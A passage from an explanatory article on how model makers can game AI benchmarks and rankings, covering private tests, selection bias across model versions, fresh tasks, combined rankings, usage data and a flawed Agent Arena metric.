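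Outsiders have to trust private tasks like FrontierCode's without seeing them, and the tasks may not stay completely secret. Singh and colleagues note that a maker running its own model for Arena can collect every prompt the model receives. Any maker can do the same when a tester sends private questions to a model on the maker's computers, unless a contract or the maker's own rules prevent it.

Makers can also tune their models to a private test without seeing its questions, if the tester lets them use it to measure unfinished models. Suppose a maker tests ten versions on 100 private tasks, and each version would solve half of such tasks in the long run. Each score has a standard error of up to five points, so the best of the ten could be nearly eight points too high on average. Running the winner again on the same tasks wouldn't fully correct this, because part of its luck comes from which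 tasks the test happens to contain. The tester would need to use new tasks, or at least limit the number of attempts and publish how many were made.

Fresh tasks are a stronger defense against memorization. OpenAI found that models had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified, which they couldn't have done with tasks written after their training. However, good tasks are expensive to write, and changing them makes it harder to compare a new model with an old one. Fresh tasks also aren't enough on their own. Arena's visitors ask new questions every day, but a maker can train for their taste in answers if it stays much the same.

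Combining many tests makes a ranking harder to game. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats each test in a combined ranking like a voter in an election, and calculates how many tests a maker would have to train on to come first. If a ranking averages ten tests, gaining 20 points on one raises a model's average by only two, though that may still be enough to take first place when the leaders are a point apart. Consulting several reviewers helps in the same way, provided they use different tests and the maker doesn't choose which reviewers to quote.

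The most promising defense is probably to take tests from real work that keeps changing, as Cursor does with its users' requests. A maker that trains for such broad, changing tests has to make its model better at the work itself. In Willison's account of the Arena dispute, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggests watching which models people use through OpenRouter, a service that makes it easy to switch between makers. Businesses there have their own private tests and bear the consequences of their mistakes. Willison worries that a single large customer could change the usage ranking by switching models. Usage also depends on price, so the most popular model may just be the cheapest one that is good enough.

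Measures based on user behavior can also reward the wrong thing. In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models partly by how users behave during long jobs, such as whether they download the files or express disapproval. One of its measures gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after the user complained, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. A model that got everything right the first time earned none. Arena corrected this in September.

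Hands-on reviews like Every's are harder to train for than a fixed test, because the staff test each model on whatever work they have that week. But makers ask for Every's opinion before it publishes, and they can act on it. If Every's editors complain about a model's commas, the maker may fix them in that model or the next one. The fix will also help other people who write for a living, but an accountant will learn a little less from Every's next favorable review, because Every's own complaints helped shape the model it is praising.
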